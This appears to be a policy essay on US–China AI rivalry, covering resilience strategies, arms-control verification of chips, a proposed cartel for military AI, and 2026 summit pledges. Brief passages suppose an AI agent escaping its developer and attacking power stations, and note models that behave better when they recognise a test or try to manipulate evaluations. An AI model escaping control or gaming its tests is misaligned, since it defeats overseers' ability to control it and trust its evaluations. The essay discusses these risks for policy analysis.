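Both parts also give the country that invests in them less reason to rush. If its AI programme can survive sabotage, it has less need to finish before somebody stops it. If it can counter new weapons, its rival gains less from using them, so the country has less to fear from coming second.

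But one state can't bring both countries to the point of never attacking. If the United States adopts the strategy alone, its protected data centres make China less likely to attack, and its countermeasures make the United States less likely to attack. China still stands to lose 100 points by falling behind, and only China can change that, by building its own countermeasures. The United States might therefore be safer if China became more resilient too. Robert McNamara suggested something similar about nuclear weapons in a 1962 interview, saying that the balance might be more stable once both sides were sure they could retaliate.

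### When a rival announces a breakthrough

Suppose China announces that its newest AI has found ways into most of the world's military networks. American intelligence agencies think there is an even chance that this is true.

In the first case, the United States has made no preparations. Its best models run at a few large sites, its power companies depend on software they can't disconnect, and its armed forces have never practised fighting without their networks. The president can order companies to skip their safety tests and deploy a stronger model, sabotage the Chinese project, or wait. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise who believed in a first-mover advantage leaned towards aggression. Attacking is also slightly better under the invented numbers, with an expected loss for the United States of about 47 points, compared with 50 for waiting.

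A prepared United States can disconnect its most sensitive networks within hours and switch to backup radios. Power companies can run their plants by hand for a while. Engineers can use American AI to search for and fix the flaws the Chinese system may have found. If these measures halve the damage China could do, the United States expects to lose 25 points by waiting and about 38 by attacking, so it can wait while its companies finish testing their next model.

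If the announcement was a bluff, like Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles, the unprepared country might have started a war over a false claim. If it was true, the prepared country is still in trouble, because China may already have stolen secrets and running power plants by hand is expensive. The preparations mostly give the prepared country time to find out what has happened.

Players in another RAND exercise, about a robot insurgency, asked for much the same things. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). Participants in 26 games about economic disruption also identified capabilities and plans they thought a government would need, according to a November 2026 report in the same *Infinite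 Potential* series. People who have just played through a crisis will naturally wish they had prepared for it, so these findings are better evidence of what governments lack than of how well the preparations would work.

### Could AI outrun the defences?

*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* praises AGI Rideout for questioning the winner-takes-all assumption, but its main objection is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, may improve itself. If so, a country that rides out the first shock might only postpone its defeat, because its rival would keep getting stronger faster than the country could adapt.

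A defence that takes a year to build has to work against whatever the rival has by then. If the rival's software doubles in efficiency every six months, it will be four times as efficient when the defence is ready. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, it will be about 4,000 times as efficient. If the defence took only two months to build, those figures would be 1.3 and four. Software efficiency isn't the same as military power, but the calculation shows why the second part of AGI Rideout has to be rapid.

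Military equipment usually takes far longer than two months to build. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines. In that scenario, before the last one was first deployed, undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's working life.

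According to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller reply that the benefits of AGI may spread gradually, that organisations may be slow to use them, and that followers may catch up. This is a good answer if progress is fairly steady, but it leaves open what a country should do if progress isn't. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, because AI was already speeding up research. The objection is therefore stronger now than when the strategy came out, though the evidence that small leads compound is still inconclusive.

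Even then, some defences wouldn't have to keep up. No hacker, however clever, can get into a computer through a network it isn't connected to. Under AGI Rideout, the United States could also keep developing AI, so the defenders could use AI nearly as good as the attackers'. The objection is much stronger against countermeasures that have to match each new weapon than against backups and disconnected systems.

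Rapid countermeasures should mean developing new defences within weeks, which still leaves people time to think. But a worried military will be tempted to let software fire back within seconds, which makes a flash war more likely.

### Would the warning come in time?

The critique also finds a contradiction in how the strategy treats intelligence gathering. Frelinger and Mueller criticise MAIM for assuming that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI, but their own strategy also depends on detection. Someone has to notice a new weapon before anyone can counter it, and AI development leaves few traces as obvious as a missile silo.

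One possible answer is that a particular weapon is easier to spot than AGI. The critique calls this distinction plausible but says that the RAND paper doesn't defend it enough. It is probably right for physical weapons, since a military has to build a swarm of drones and test it somewhere. It works much less well for hacking, because a new method of attack may exist only as software until somebody uses it. IAPS concedes that a sudden improvement in algorithms could surprise China. The United States could be surprised in the same way.

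Backups help even when a government has no warning of a threat. A hospital that can work without its computers is better protected whether an outage is caused by a Chinese attack, a criminal gang or a faulty update. A government that doesn't trust its intelligence should therefore spend more of its money on general resilience and less on countering particular weapons.

### Does hardening look like preparation for war?

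A country that moves its computers underground and puts guards around its scientists may seem to expect retaliation for something it is about to do. The Cold War powers had the same worry about missile defences. A defence that couldn't stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike, so a country that had one might be more willing to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, partly for this reason.

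*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* argues that Frelinger and Mueller wrongly assume Chinese leaders would share their view of resilience, when Beijing might instead conclude that the United States was preparing to pull ahead and seize a monopoly. It finds no adequate answer to this problem in the RAND paper, though Mueller's earlier chapter on preventive war recognises how hard it is to reassure a suspicious government.

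Protecting data centres can backfire. Suppose the invented state at first sees a 40 percent chance of domination, which is below its threshold of 45 percent, so it doesn't attack. Its rival then starts to protect its data centres, and the state becomes alarmed and raises its estimate to 60 percent. If the protection is strong enough that an attack would remove only a third of the danger, the threshold rises to 90 percent and the state still doesn't attack. If the protection is weak and an attack would remove 60 percent of the danger, the threshold is 50 percent and the state attacks. Half-finished protection can therefore be worse than none, because it frightens the other state without doing much to stop it. The danger is greatest during construction, when the other state may think this is its last chance to attack.

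Some measures alarm rival states much less than others. Installing manual controls in a water plant threatens nobody. Spreading data centres around the country looks like good engineering if it takes ten years, but like mobilisation if it is done in a week. The United States could also promise restraint, as Mazarr proposes, without waiting for China, although China might not believe it.

AI Futures' *AI 2040* recommends almost the opposite of hardening data centres. In its plan, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". This would reassure rivals that nobody could safely build superintelligence in defiance of everyone else. But the plan needs other countries to take part, and a state that left its data centres exposed alone would mostly be inviting an attack.

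### What does resilience cost?

Security checks, spare equipment and spreading computing over many sites can slow research. If they slow American progress by 10 percent, the United States loses about 1.2 months of its lead every year, and a seven-month lead lasts a little under six years. If they slow it by 30 percent, the lead lasts less than two years.

But a protected programme loses less to theft and sabotage. If an unprotected programme had a 10 percent chance each year of losing a whole year's work, it would lose 1.2 months a year on average, the same as the 10 percent slowdown from security. Security that removed this risk completely would therefore cause no net delay on average. If it also kept China from stealing American models, it might even lengthen the lead.

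Frelinger and Mueller want their strategy to avoid disrupting American progress, and according to the anonymous critic they call it relatively cheap. The critic thinks they don't support this well enough. The objection seems fair for measures inside AI companies, since Mueller has written that security slows research. It applies less to measures elsewhere in the country, because teaching a power company to run without AI doesn't take anyone away from an AI lab.

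It's also unclear who would pay. Private companies own most of the data centres, and each would rather spend its money on staying ahead. A company gains little from protecting itself if a careless supplier can still bring it down. The government could require or subsidise protection, but a company with customers and investors around the world might resist being treated as part of national defence.

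### Does the race end when somebody builds AGI?

A country has less reason to take risks to be first if being first matters less than what it does afterwards. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. He expects a diffusion marathon, in which what matters most is how well a country spreads AI through its economy, whereas national security officials tend to imagine a sprint to AGI that somebody will win within a few years.

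Ding made the historical case for this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States gained more economically by spreading machine tools and methods of making interchangeable parts through many industries. The United States had more engineers who could put the new machines to use. Sebastian Mallaby applied a similar idea to AI in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma* (July 2026), saying that the race might depend less on who first builds the smartest model than on who puts AI to work.

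If this is right, skipping a month of safety tests isn't worth the risk, because a month matters little in a competition that lasts decades. A preventive attack also makes less sense, because bombing can't destroy an advantage that is spread over millions of workplaces.

The theory assumes that people will have to do the slow work of adopting AGI, as they did with earlier technologies. An AGI that could redesign factories and train its own users might spread much faster. Wide use could also produce the growing lead that Ding's argument plays down, as it sometimes does in Sytsma's model. And a country that hurries to put AI everywhere will have more accidents.

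### The pentathlon

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, agrees with Ding about the marathon but thinks he leaves out the cost of these accidents. Jackson, a RAND researcher, describes five races:

- to develop AGI
- to use AI throughout the economy
- to dominate the global AI ecosystem
- to gain military and intelligence power from AI
- to avoid a race to the bottom in safety that ends in a large-scale disaster

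He argues that a country good at the last will also do better at the other four.

His reasoning comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in some complicated systems. Small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw, and if the parts of the system are closely connected, there is no time to intervene. AI agents act quickly and are becoming part of systems that were already like this. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, only one in five said it had a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

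Jackson therefore measures success by net benefit, meaning AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He describes four possible futures, comparing AI accidents to fires. In the first, there are occasional small fires. In the second, the fires are larger or more frequent, but the benefits still slightly exceed the damage. In the third, there are wildfires, and the damage slightly exceeds the benefits. In the fourth, there is a firestorm, and the damage is far greater than the benefits, though humanity survives.

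He illustrates the two middle futures with a country that wins the sprint and a runner-up that gets the same AI later but has 5 percent lower costs. The table extends this example to all four futures, with invented numbers that fit his descriptions. In the table, AI brings each country 100 points of benefit a year, and the runner-up starts five years late.

| Future | Winner's yearly cost | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up moves ahead in total |
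|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fires | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 405 years |
| Larger fires | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 16 years |
| Wildfires | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | From the start |
| Firestorm | 200 | −100 | −90 | From the start |

In the last two futures, the runner-up is ahead from the start because the winner loses points before the runner-up has AI. A shorter head start makes resilience more valuable. If the winner's head start were seven months, about the lead the United States has had over China, the runner-up in the second future would move ahead in just under two years.

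The result depends on the runner-up getting equally good AI. If the winner's AI stayed slightly better and brought in 105 points a year, the winner would net 15 points a year in the second future and the runner-up would never catch up. The illustration also assumes the winner's accidents don't hurt anyone else. If they took 5 points a year from the runner-up while it waited, it would need about 22 years to catch up instead of 16. Jackson expects accidents to spread across borders in the worse futures.

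The losses he reports have so far been modest and have fallen mostly on whoever caused them. This looks most like the scenario of small fires, in which a 5 percent saving hardly affects who comes out ahead. His argument is more persuasive as insurance against the other scenarios than as a plan for winning in this one. It also leaves out human extinction, after which no country would have a net benefit to compare.

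Many of the measures Jackson recommends are fairly ordinary. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour. The operator of a data centre can build a way to switch off one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down the whole building. Power and telephone networks can keep older ways of working, even if these are less efficient. Jackson also suggests a scheme for the public to report AI misbehaviour, modelled on the American "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism.

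These measures overlap with AGI Rideout, but the country benefits from them even if China never does anything hostile, which partly answers the objection that resilience is too expensive. Jackson finds that the national strategies of the United States and China both mention AI risk, but that neither treats managing it as a source of national advantage.

### RAND's archetypal strategies

Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, offer six archetypal strategies for choosing what the United States wants from AI. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a newsletter written with chatbots, describes the fourth as ensuring domestic safety and alignment through safety institutions, licences for models and the ability to respond quickly to trouble. The main risk of this strategy is slower innovation. AGI Rideout and Jackson's plan are closest to it, although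 AGI Rideout adds military countermeasures and neither depends on licensing. Ding's marathon is closer to the fifth strategy, which aims to improve Americans' jobs, health care and education, but he is more interested in national power. None of the three plans resembles the archetype that relies on sustaining American dominance and so risks a global backlash.

RAND has since published a different set of seven archetypes, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises in his newsletter *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). Three aim at coexistence with advanced AI: American dominance, joint development with China, and preparedness. Three others are meant to keep the world free of dangerous AI: a moratorium, threats to destroy foreign programmes, and, if everything else fails, protected settlements where some people could survive. The last is acceleration, which relies on markets and competition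 to produce safety along the way.

AGI Rideout and the pentathlon fit mainly under preparedness, because preparedness includes the ability to absorb AI incidents and recover from them. But it also includes independent evaluation, voluntary commitments and releasing AI in phases, so it would restrain developers more than AGI Rideout does. Ding's marathon could fit under preparedness or acceleration, depending on how carefully a country spreads its AI.

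The RAND paper recommends spending money now to keep several of the seven strategies possible, rather than choosing one, because nobody knows how close the danger is, whether people can live safely with advanced AI, whether rivals can agree to hold back, whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, or whether anyone could suppress another country's programme. AGI Rideout has a similar aim but works best if no state can gain a decisive advantage, because simply surviving the transition then has some merit. If the danger is very close, the RAND paper favours strategies that build defences and buy time. AGI Rideout builds defences but doesn't slow AI down.

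Clark thinks the United States is mostly following the acceleration strategy, which he compares to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. AGI Rideout would add the seatbelts and perhaps the headlights, but not the brakes, because a country that slows down alone may be overtaken.

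## What can rivals agree on while they still compete?

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had also discussed banning underground tests, but these are hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, while the Soviets offered two or three. So the three powers banned the tests they could detect from a distance and kept developing bombs through underground tests. The arms race continued, but the treaty greatly reduced the radioactive fallout reaching everybody's food.

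The United States and China could make a similar bargain over AI, agreeing on a few common precautions and competing over everything else. They would have to concede much less than under a moratorium on superintelligence or a promise to share the gains from AI.

### Interests the rivals share

Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, expects the two countries to find common ground on human oversight of AI. Neither gains if the other completely loses control of its systems, because an escaped AI wouldn't stay within one country. Both also want to keep the best models away from terrorists and smaller states, even though each would like to steal from the other. Brundage suggests that each might even prefer its rival to have good security. Similarly, a government may occasionally want to tamper with its rival's nuclear command system, but it generally wants the rival's warheads under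 firm control. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the electronic locks that keep people without a code from arming a nuclear weapon, partly in the hope that the Soviets would copy them.

Both countries also want to stop AI from helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Brundage thinks widely available AI will eventually be able to do this. Until then, only the most capable models make a big difference to an attacker, so safeguards on those models give everyone else time to prepare. One rule he suggests compares the cost of working out a dangerous technique without the model to the cost of getting it from the model. If the technique would cost $200,000 to work out without the model, and testers can get it from the model with $50,000 of effort, the developer would have to give notice before releasing the model. If testers need $500,000, the developer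 could release it without notice, because the model adds little to the danger.

These interests aren't equally strong on both sides. Chinese companies publish more of their best models than American companies do, so a strict rule about dangerous models would disrupt the Chinese companies' business more. A rule against theft also achieves little if another company gives away an equally capable model. And some safety research makes AI more reliable and therefore more useful, so a country that shares it helps its competitor.

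Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point to a narrower common interest in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). A cyberattack by an AI agent can spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains, so both governments want to contain it early. But admitting a failure hurts whoever reports it, and may also show attackers where the weakness is.

### What inspectors could check

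Common interests aren't enough if each side expects the other to cheat. Brundage thinks an agreement would need common standards for safety and security, ways to verify that everyone follows them, and incentives to take part. Work on all three is advancing more slowly than AI, although he expects that work to cost a trivial amount compared with what companies spend on building AI.

Verification can start with chips, because developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train the best models and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that chip factories need. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity. Governments can therefore roughly estimate a rival's computing power. This will get harder as China makes more of its own chips, but Brundage thinks it could remain possible as long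 as the factories are extremely expensive, because that makes them hard to hide.

Brundage doubts that anyone could tell from outside whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work, or authorised or unauthorised work. He suggests that countries instead account for how they use their computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a country could show how it had used most of its capacity. The unaccounted-for remainder is "dark compute", and the parties would try to keep it too small to matter.

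The share of chips that inspectors can safely miss depends on how efficient the algorithms are. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips, and reaching a banned level of capability takes 100,000 of them for 100 days. If inspectors can't account for 5 percent of the chips, the country could do the banned work on those in 200 days. The table shows how this changes as software becomes more efficient, using the same two rates of progress as before, a doubling every six months and a doubling every month once AI does the research.

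| Chips that inspectors can't account for | Time needed today | Time needed in six months, with slow progress | Time needed in six months, with fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 days | 100 days | 3 days |
| 1% | 1,000 days | 500 days | 16 days |

Nuclear negotiators use a similar measure called breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb after breaking an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more. An AI agreement with good record-keeping could give comparable warning if progress were slow. If progress were fast, it could be nearly useless within six months unless it also covered the research that makes the software more efficient, which is much harder to see than a data centre.

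Special hardware might also certify that a company hasn't changed certain properties of an AI system, without revealing anything else about it. Independent auditors could test a model and its safeguards, but an audit covers only the model that the auditors receive, and some models behave better when they recognise a test. Brundage admits that nobody could check the many smaller AI systems in use, and expects verification to work only for the most advanced ones. Earlier arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, so he wants governments to begin with easier steps, such as visits to each other's laboratories, joint research on AI safety, and advance notice of major new models.

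### What would make cheating a bad bet?

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that cheating gains a state $G$ points if nobody finds out in time, and costs it $P$ points if somebody does. If $q$ is the chance of discovery, the state does better by keeping the agreement when

$$q > \frac{G}{G+P}$$

The less a government expects to gain from winning, the weaker the inspections can be. If it would gain 20 points by cheating and lose 30 if caught, inspectors have to catch only 40 percent of cheats to deter it. If it would gain 300 points by secretly building AGI, because the winner takes everything, they have to catch 91 percent.

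Brundage would raise $P$ by making access to chips conditional on good behaviour. Chips could contain a switch that lets the supplier turn them off remotely. Other penalties include tariffs, limits on financial transactions and, in extreme cases, a credible threat of military action. He distinguishes this threat from the preemptive war he fears, because it would be based on standards that everybody knew in advance. Knowing the standards would help the threatened state avoid an attack, but an attack would be just as dangerous, and the objections to MAIM would apply to it too. He also wants rewards, such as early access to commercially useful AI.

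Chip controls are an uneven incentive, since American companies and their partners would operate them and Chinese companies would have the most to lose. China has some leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths. American leverage may also be shrinking. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. In the same interview, he guessed that China was many years behind (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

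### A cartel for military AI

In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think that a treaty to control AI itself would fail however good its inspection methods were. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and both are spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Nuclear technology also has both uses, but an inspector who visits a power plant learns little about the country's tanks or its other industries. An inspector who examined an AI model closely enough to rule out military use might see its algorithms, its training data and the government's plans for it, which few states would accept.

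How much this contradicts Brundage's hopes for verification depends largely on the rule. The dead zone is a much bigger problem for a ban on military AI than for a rule that nobody trains a very large model without safety tests. Inspectors enforcing the ban have to find out what a system is for, while the testing rule mainly requires them to know how much computing power a company used and whether it did the tests.

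Vaynman and Volpe would make weapons that use AI easy to recognise rather than restrict AI itself. In their example, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, while their space programmes kept launching liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Neither country did this for arms control, but it made missiles easy to tell from space rockets.

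Without a deliberate effort to prevent it, AI will probably make military equipment harder to tell apart from civilian equipment. A warship used to need quarters for its crew. If AI can steer a cargo ship, a navy could add missile launchers without adding crew quarters, and the ship might look the same as any other cargo ship. Armies already convert civilian technology to military use quickly, as the use of commercial drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh showed.

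The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would put a cryptographic watermark in every military AI system, or run such systems on special chips and separate networks. They would also design military AI so that people could follow how it reached a decision. Members would audit one another and make these standards a condition for receiving military AI or security guarantees. Vaynman and Volpe reject having one country impose rules on everyone, because too many others can develop AI. They also consider an agreement between two powers too narrow, since companies and other governments matter too.

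A state might want others to recognise its weapons because a hidden weapon doesn't deter anyone. It might also want its rivals to be able to tell a delivery drone from an armed one, so that they don't have to assume the worst about every drone. But a state that wants to surprise its enemy would hide its weapons, and it could do so by leaving out the watermark. A missing watermark therefore wouldn't prove that a system is civilian, and an inspector who checked the unmarked systems would be back in the dead zone. A rule requiring watermarks would still be useful if somebody found an unmarked system inside a missile, because that would be clear evidence of cheating.

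Vaynman and Volpe accept that states will be tempted to cheat. They think a cartel can work only if a secret advantage would be brief and fairly small, if reaching AGI first wouldn't let a state eliminate its adversaries, and if the rules don't expose companies' secrets. So the cartel, like the inspections in the example, works best when the race isn't winner-takes-all. It also addresses only some disasters. It could make a flash war or a mistaken attack less likely, but a commercial laboratory could lose control of a civilian model without breaking any of the cartel's rules.

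### Would companies and outsiders go along?

Companies have joined restrictive schemes before, and Vaynman and Volpe give three reasons. Some wanted a higher price, as with wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, which some large retailers insist on. Others feared being shut out of regulated markets, which under the Chemical Weapons Convention could have cost American chemical companies as much as $600 million a year. The third reason is help from governments. Under the Kimberley Process, which aims to keep diamonds that finance rebel armies off the market, customs services in 86 countries do checks that no diamond company could do alone.

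AI companies would probably join for similar reasons. If armed forces bought only systems that met the standard, companies that wanted to sell to them would have to comply. The cost might also be modest, since the rules wouldn't cover products for ordinary customers. Companies would resist much more if auditors wanted to inspect those products as well.

The chemical companies feared losing business only because governments had already written the treaty. That fear can't start a cartel by itself, so the American and Chinese governments would have to agree first. A scheme that suits an industry may also be weak. Global Witness, which had campaigned against conflict diamonds, left the Kimberley Process in 2011, partly because the scheme hadn't dealt with abuses in Zimbabwe's diamond fields.

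Outsiders are a harder problem. The model for dealing with them is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports to countries that don't accept safeguards. It kept India from buying sensitive technology until 2008, when India obtained a disputed exemption. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still has nuclear weapons. China joined the group in 2004 and has since supplied Pakistan with more reactors, arguing that an older agreement covers them. The group put outsiders at a disadvantage, but it didn't make them all comply or stop its own members from making exceptions for friendly countries.

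An AI cartel would have less to withhold than a nuclear cartel, which can restrict access to uranium. A country can download a capable AI model and put it in a drone. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials, whereas Brundage relies on choke points in the supply of chips. Both can be right, because training the best model takes a vast number of chips and running a small one takes few. A cartel could therefore put pressure on a country that wanted to build frontier AI, but would have little influence over a militia with cheap drones. A partial agreement could still be worthwhile. France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward, but the signatories' restraint reduced the fallout.

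### What Washington and Beijing have promised

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't set up any way to check whether either country keeps this promise. Hardly any leader wants software to start a nuclear war, which made the promise easy to make and gives both countries a reason to keep it. The presidents didn't rule out using AI to detect an attack or advise a leader, and a mistaken warning could be dangerous even if a human makes the final decision.

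Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington that September. Before the September summit, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic and trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November 2026, while China's State Council said "in" November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still used "AI".

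China and the US also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). None of this restricted what either country could build. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the officials' exchange was still due. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government had said publicly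 who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as banning autonomous AI in "major military actions". The difference matters because a system that shoots down incoming missiles might break the broad version but be acceptable under the narrow one. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that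 neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue. It remains unclear whether the officials held their own exchange in November and, if so, what it produced.

The incident channel may be the most useful of these promises. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company and attacks American power stations. Washington might take this for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick warning from Beijing, with technical details that help the Americans stop the agent, could prevent a war. Washington would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had attacked on purpose could also call the attack an accident. The warning would be more convincing if Beijing had visibly shut down the company's systems.

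A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after they learned in the Cuban missile crisis how slowly their messages travelled. The United States and China have agreed on an AI channel before a comparable crisis, which is an achievement even if they haven't yet settled the details.

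### Where the two governments stand

The American government wants both to talk about accidents and to stay ahead. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said these curbs would test the two countries' improved relations.

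Trump has become somewhat more open about the risks but still opposes strict rules. According to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This position leaves room for an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods, but it is hard to reconcile with binding safety standards, which are the first thing Brundage thinks an agreement needs.

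China's leaders talk more about keeping AI under control. In September the Chinese government called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). In November *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

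The essay is good evidence that the party takes the subject seriously, since its journal doesn't publish such warnings carelessly, but weaker evidence that China would accept limits on its own companies. China is behind, so it would gain from a slowdown that affected the leader most, and a government can sincerely fear AI while hoping that its rival will stop first. American officials are tempted to resist a common limit, because a country that is ahead has more to lose from one.

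### Can a pact work without trust?

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries need only agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige both to slow or pause certain kinds of AI development. They could still disagree about censorship, surveillance or how fast AI should advance. Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, gives examples of such signs, including a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of chips. The countries would have to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement served their own interests.

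The 1963 test ban supports Wagman, because the signatories mostly kept it despite their deep distrust of each other. But each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a huge weapons programme. Of Wagman's warning signs, only the jump in chip use resembles an atmospheric test. The others would appear first inside companies, which is why she thinks that independent evaluators in each company, as Amodei has proposed, could help. China and the United States would each have to believe evaluators based in the other country.

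Her plan might also have required American companies to brake first, depending on where the two governments set the limits, because those companies had already seen some of these signs when she wrote in September. The American government would then have to give up some of its lead in exchange for a Chinese promise to brake later. It might still accept if it thought the danger was great enough.

Penalties would also be hard to impose on the United States or China. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat business with those countries more cautiously. This works well against small countries that need foreign banks. Nobody has comparable leverage over either the United States or China except the other, and each would expect retaliation for using it.

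Sarah Kreps thinks competing states can agree on little more than modest steps. She said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the same article thought small steps could lead to deeper cooperation later. The record so far fits her view. In two years the two governments have promised to keep humans in charge of some military decisions, to talk, and to warn each other about accidents, but they have done nothing that would set either of them back much in the race.

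This doesn't show that Wagman is wrong, because neither government has seriously tried the verification her plan depends on. Zhang and Du take a position between hers and Kreps's. They think the United States can cooperate on safety without having to trust China, share its own best models or slow down. Such cooperation is easy to maintain, since a country gains very little by cheating on an exchange of testing methods. But it leaves the main causes of a dangerous race in place, because companies can still skip tests and build systems they can't control.

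The modest steps could still make the ambitious ones easier. Inspectors can't enforce a limit until both countries agree on how to measure what a model can do, and comparing testing methods is a reasonable place to start. The two governments may not have much time if AI research keeps speeding up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could name the people who will answer the incident channel and have them practise using it, without either country falling behind in the race.
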